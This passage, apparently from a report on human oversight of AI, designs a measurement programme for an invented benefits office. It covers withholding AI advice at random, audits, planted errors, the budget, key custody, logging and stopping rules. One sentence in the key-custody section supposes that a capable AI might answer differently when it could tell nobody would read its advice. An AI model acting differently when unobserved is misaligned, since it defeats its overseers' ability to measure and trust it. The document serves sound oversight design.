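The cases where the AI's advice is hidden also need a check, because hiding it could cause more wrong decisions. In 1,000 of these 5,000 cases, the reviewer's unaided answer differs from the AI's. Suppose the reviewers are right in only 45% of those 1,000. Their contribution to accuracy without the advice is then 20% × (0.45 − 0.55), or −2.0 points, compared with +1.0 with it. Hiding the advice would therefore lower accuracy by 3 points and cause about 150 more wrong decisions a year.

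The office can prevent many of these errors by adding a second reviewer, as suggested above for refused benefit advances. She decides all 1,000 files before anything takes effect, without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the AI's. Her work takes about 333 hours. Her answer settles each case, but the first reviewer's answer still counts in the measurement.

The difference of 3 points is what the advice is worth to these reviewers today, including any skill they have lost by using it.

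### Two thousand audits without a grave error

The office draws 2,000 cases at random from the whole caseload for the audit holdout. These cases will contain many ordinary mistakes, but suppose that none contains a grave one, such as cutting off a family's only income without grounds.

If the true rate of grave errors is r, the chance of finding none in 2,000 files is

(1 − r)^2,000

If the rate were 0.15%, the chance of finding no grave errors would be about 5%. The office can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate isn't higher than 0.15%, but it can't rule out a rate that high, which would mean 150 families in 100,000 cases. In general, if an audit of n files finds no grave errors, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. To rule out more than ten grave errors a year, the office would need 30,000 clean audits, which would take 10,000 hours, or three-quarters of the time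 its reviewers spend on all their assisted cases.

Planting errors is a cheaper way to find out whether people would catch a rare mistake. Airport security in the United States projects images of guns and other threats onto X-rays of real luggage. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the inspectors already know. The office could add wrong recommendations to 300 closed or fictional files and mix the files into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

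The catch rate depends on which errors the office plants, and it doesn't measure how often the AI makes them. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the rate probably overstates how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

### Routing within skill groups

The office has five groups of ten reviewers, and each group is qualified for a different kind of case. The office randomly assigns each case to an on-duty reviewer in the right group and records each reviewer's probability of being chosen. If some reviewers suit a case better, the office can give them higher odds, within limits, as conferences do.

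Routing and withholding together can show something that neither shows alone. Suppose reviewers refuse 25% of cases on average, and the office measures how much their refusal rates vary within groups. Some variation arises by chance even if all reviewers apply the same standard, so the office subtracts it:

true spread = √(observed spread² − chance spread²)

Each reviewer has about 1,900 cases with the advice shown and about 100 with it hidden. On the shown cases, the observed standard deviation between reviewers is 3.0 points and chance alone would produce 1.0. Subtracting the variances leaves a true spread of 2.8. On the hidden cases, the observed spread is 7.4 and chance would produce 4.3, which leaves 6.0, though this last figure could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 8. Even so, the advice is clearly making reviewers decide more alike, and the audits can show whether their more uniform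 decisions are also better.

Random routing takes no extra reviewing time, so the budget doesn't include the loss seen in Peru from not using managers' knowledge. An office that suspects this loss is large could let managers assign a tenth of the cases, chosen at random, and compare the results with those of the randomly routed cases.

### The annual budget

In the table, each audited file takes 20 minutes, and each planted error takes 30 minutes to prepare and 8 minutes to review.

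| Item | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden advice | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Second look at hidden disagreements | 1,000 | 333 |
| Blind audit of overrides | 500 | 167 |
| Audit holdout | 2,000 | 667 |
| Planted errors | 300 | 190 |
| Half-time analyst | | 800 |
| Total | | 3,157 |

At an assumed $50 an hour, the programme costs about $158,000 a year, or $1.58 per decision. It adds 24% to the reviewing workload. Without the AI, the office would need about 33,300 hours instead of 13,300, so the programme uses about a sixth of the time the AI saves.

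A cheaper version would hide the advice in 1% of cases, review the 200 disagreements among them again, audit 500 overrides and 500 random cases, and employ the analyst for 400 hours. It would take about 1,000 hours and cost $50,000. It would not detect a change of three or four points in a year, and it couldn't rule out grave errors at a rate below about 0.6%.

The programme needs an analyst, although this is the item an office might most like to cut. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) points out that testing whether oversight works takes far more expertise in experiments than filling in a checklist. Without someone who has that expertise, nobody would read the files the other items produce.

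The budget also pays for useful training data. If the supplier trains a new model on the office's assisted decisions, that model partly learns from the old model's advice. The hidden cases give the supplier 5,000 decisions a year that the advice didn't directly influence.

### Who holds the key

Anyone who can predict which cases will have their advice hidden can arrange for particular cases to avoid selection. The office should therefore give the assignment key, a secret number, to someone outside the line of management, such as the office's external auditor. That person runs a small program that combines the key with each case number to produce what looks like a random number between 0 and 1. If the result is below 0.05, the office's system hides the advice.

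In January, the auditor can also publish a fingerprint of the key, a code computed from the key that doesn't reveal it. The following January, an outside checker can use the key to repeat every draw, and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has replaced the key. A person who withdraws a claim and files it again should keep the first draw, so that nobody can refile to get a better one.

The system should compute and store the recommendation first, then assign the reviewer, and then decide whether to show the advice. This order matters because a sufficiently capable AI might answer differently if it could tell that nobody would read its advice on a case.

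Reviewers should also see an on-screen notice whenever AI advice is withheld at random. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants are told that the AI gives advice only where it is likely to help, and the AI then withholds advice on two randomly chosen tasks. A reviewer who thought advice was missing for that reason might treat the case as unusually easy or unusually hard.

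### What to log

For each case, the log needs:

- the time it arrived, its skill group, who was on duty and each person's probability of getting it;
- the version of the model, its recommendation and any threshold behind it;
- the result of the draw, and whether the reviewer actually saw the advice;
- the reviewer's first decision, the time taken, the final decision and the result of any audit or appeal;
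- any exemption, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it.

Such data is hard to collect. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found in 2016 that some airports' results from the projected-threat tests had never reached the national database, partly because of incompatible software. A monthly count would reveal such failures. With about 8,300 cases a month, the office should expect 417 hidden cases, and the number will rarely fall below 378 or rise above 456 by chance. If the log contains only 340, someone should find out why the rest are missing.

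The log also helps to explain changes in agreement. If unaided agreement with the AI rises from 80% to 86% after a software update, the analyst can run last year's model on this year's hidden cases. If reviewers agree with the old model only 80% of the time, as before, the new model is probably closer to what they already thought. If they agree with the old model 86% of the time too, either the cases or the reviewers have changed. To find out which, the office can ask reviewers to decide 1,000 of last year's closed files without advice, giving nobody a file they have handled before. This takes another 333 hours, so it makes sense only in a year when agreement has changed.

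### Urgent cases

Some people can't wait for a slower decision or a second look. Chislett and colleagues argue that where patients could come to harm without an intervention, it may be unjustifiable to withhold a risk score, even from volunteers. The office should exempt urgent cases, such as an eviction this week or a threat to a child, before the draw and on grounds written down in advance.

Exempting cases after the draw would distort the results. Suppose reviewers could ask to see the hidden advice when a case seemed difficult, and did so in 500 of the 5,000 hidden cases. Without it, they would have agreed with the AI on half of those 500. If the office dropped them from the analysis, agreement in the remaining 4,500 would be 83.3%, and the gap would appear to be 11.7 points instead of 15.

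Some emergencies will still be discovered after the draw. The reviewer should then be able to see the advice as soon as they record a provisional answer, which takes a few seconds and preserves the measurement. The office should publish the share of exempt cases, because its results don't apply to them. Hurried reviewers may rely on the AI most in these cases, so the audit holdout should include them after the decisions have taken effect.

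### When to stop and when to act

Each year's programme should end automatically unless someone renews it and names a decision that the last results informed. The office can also reduce the share of hidden cases when little is changing. It might start at 5%, drop to 1% after a stable year, and return to 5% for three months after each major update, so that the gap would be measured to within about 2.2 points.

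A rule for stopping early needs an outcome the office records for every case, such as whether the decision was overturned on appeal. If decisions made without the AI advice are overturned significantly more often than those made with it, the office should show the advice again. Appeals arrive late, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour, so the auditor should also be able to stop the programme after a single serious incident.

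Checking the results more often raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who checks the accumulating results every quarter at the usual 5% threshold has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a p-value below 0.018 at each check keeps that chance near 5%.

The office also needs rules for acting on what it learns about its reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes standing measures of oversight for AI developers, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither of the companies it discusses has proposed values at which such measures would trigger limits. The invented office might require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the advice if the gap rises above 20 points, and require a second opinion on each override if the audits show that overrides are making decisions worse. It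 might give reviewers more time per case if they catch fewer than 70% of planted errors. These numbers are judgements, and the office should set them before it sees the results.

### How to cheat

Suppose reviewers inflate their apparent influence by overriding the AI in another 2% of cases, where either answer is defensible, and half of these extra overrides are right. The override rate rises from 5% to 7%, and the gap between shown and hidden cases falls from 15 points to 13. The audited contribution stays at 1.0 point because the right and wrong overrides cancel out. An office that publishes only its override rate would reward this behaviour, so it should publish the audited contribution as well.

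When the AI's advice is hidden, a reviewer can still ask a private chatbot or try to guess the advice. Either would raise unaided agreement with the AI and make its advice seem less influential than it is. If hidden cases take 8 minutes instead of 20, the reviewer may be using a chatbot. Reviewers have less reason to cheat if the office adjusts their targets for the slower hidden cases and, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, makes sure that overriding the AI doesn't harm their careers.

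Managers have more ways to cheat, and a stronger motive if a regulator or a minister reads the results. They can label awkward cases urgent, choose lenient auditors or hint at when the planted errors are coming. They can also change what counts as an override. If a request for one more document counts as a departure from the AI's advice, the office can double its override rate without changing any outcomes. The auditor should therefore control the definitions as well as the key, and recalculate earlier years whenever a definition changes.

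A manager can raise the audited human contribution by making the AI worse. If the office switches to a cheaper model that makes more obvious mistakes, reviewers will correct them and appear to add more value, while the public gets no better decisions than before. The office should publish the accuracy of its final decisions every year, measured on the audit holdout, so that people don't mistake a decline in the AI for an improvement in the reviewers.
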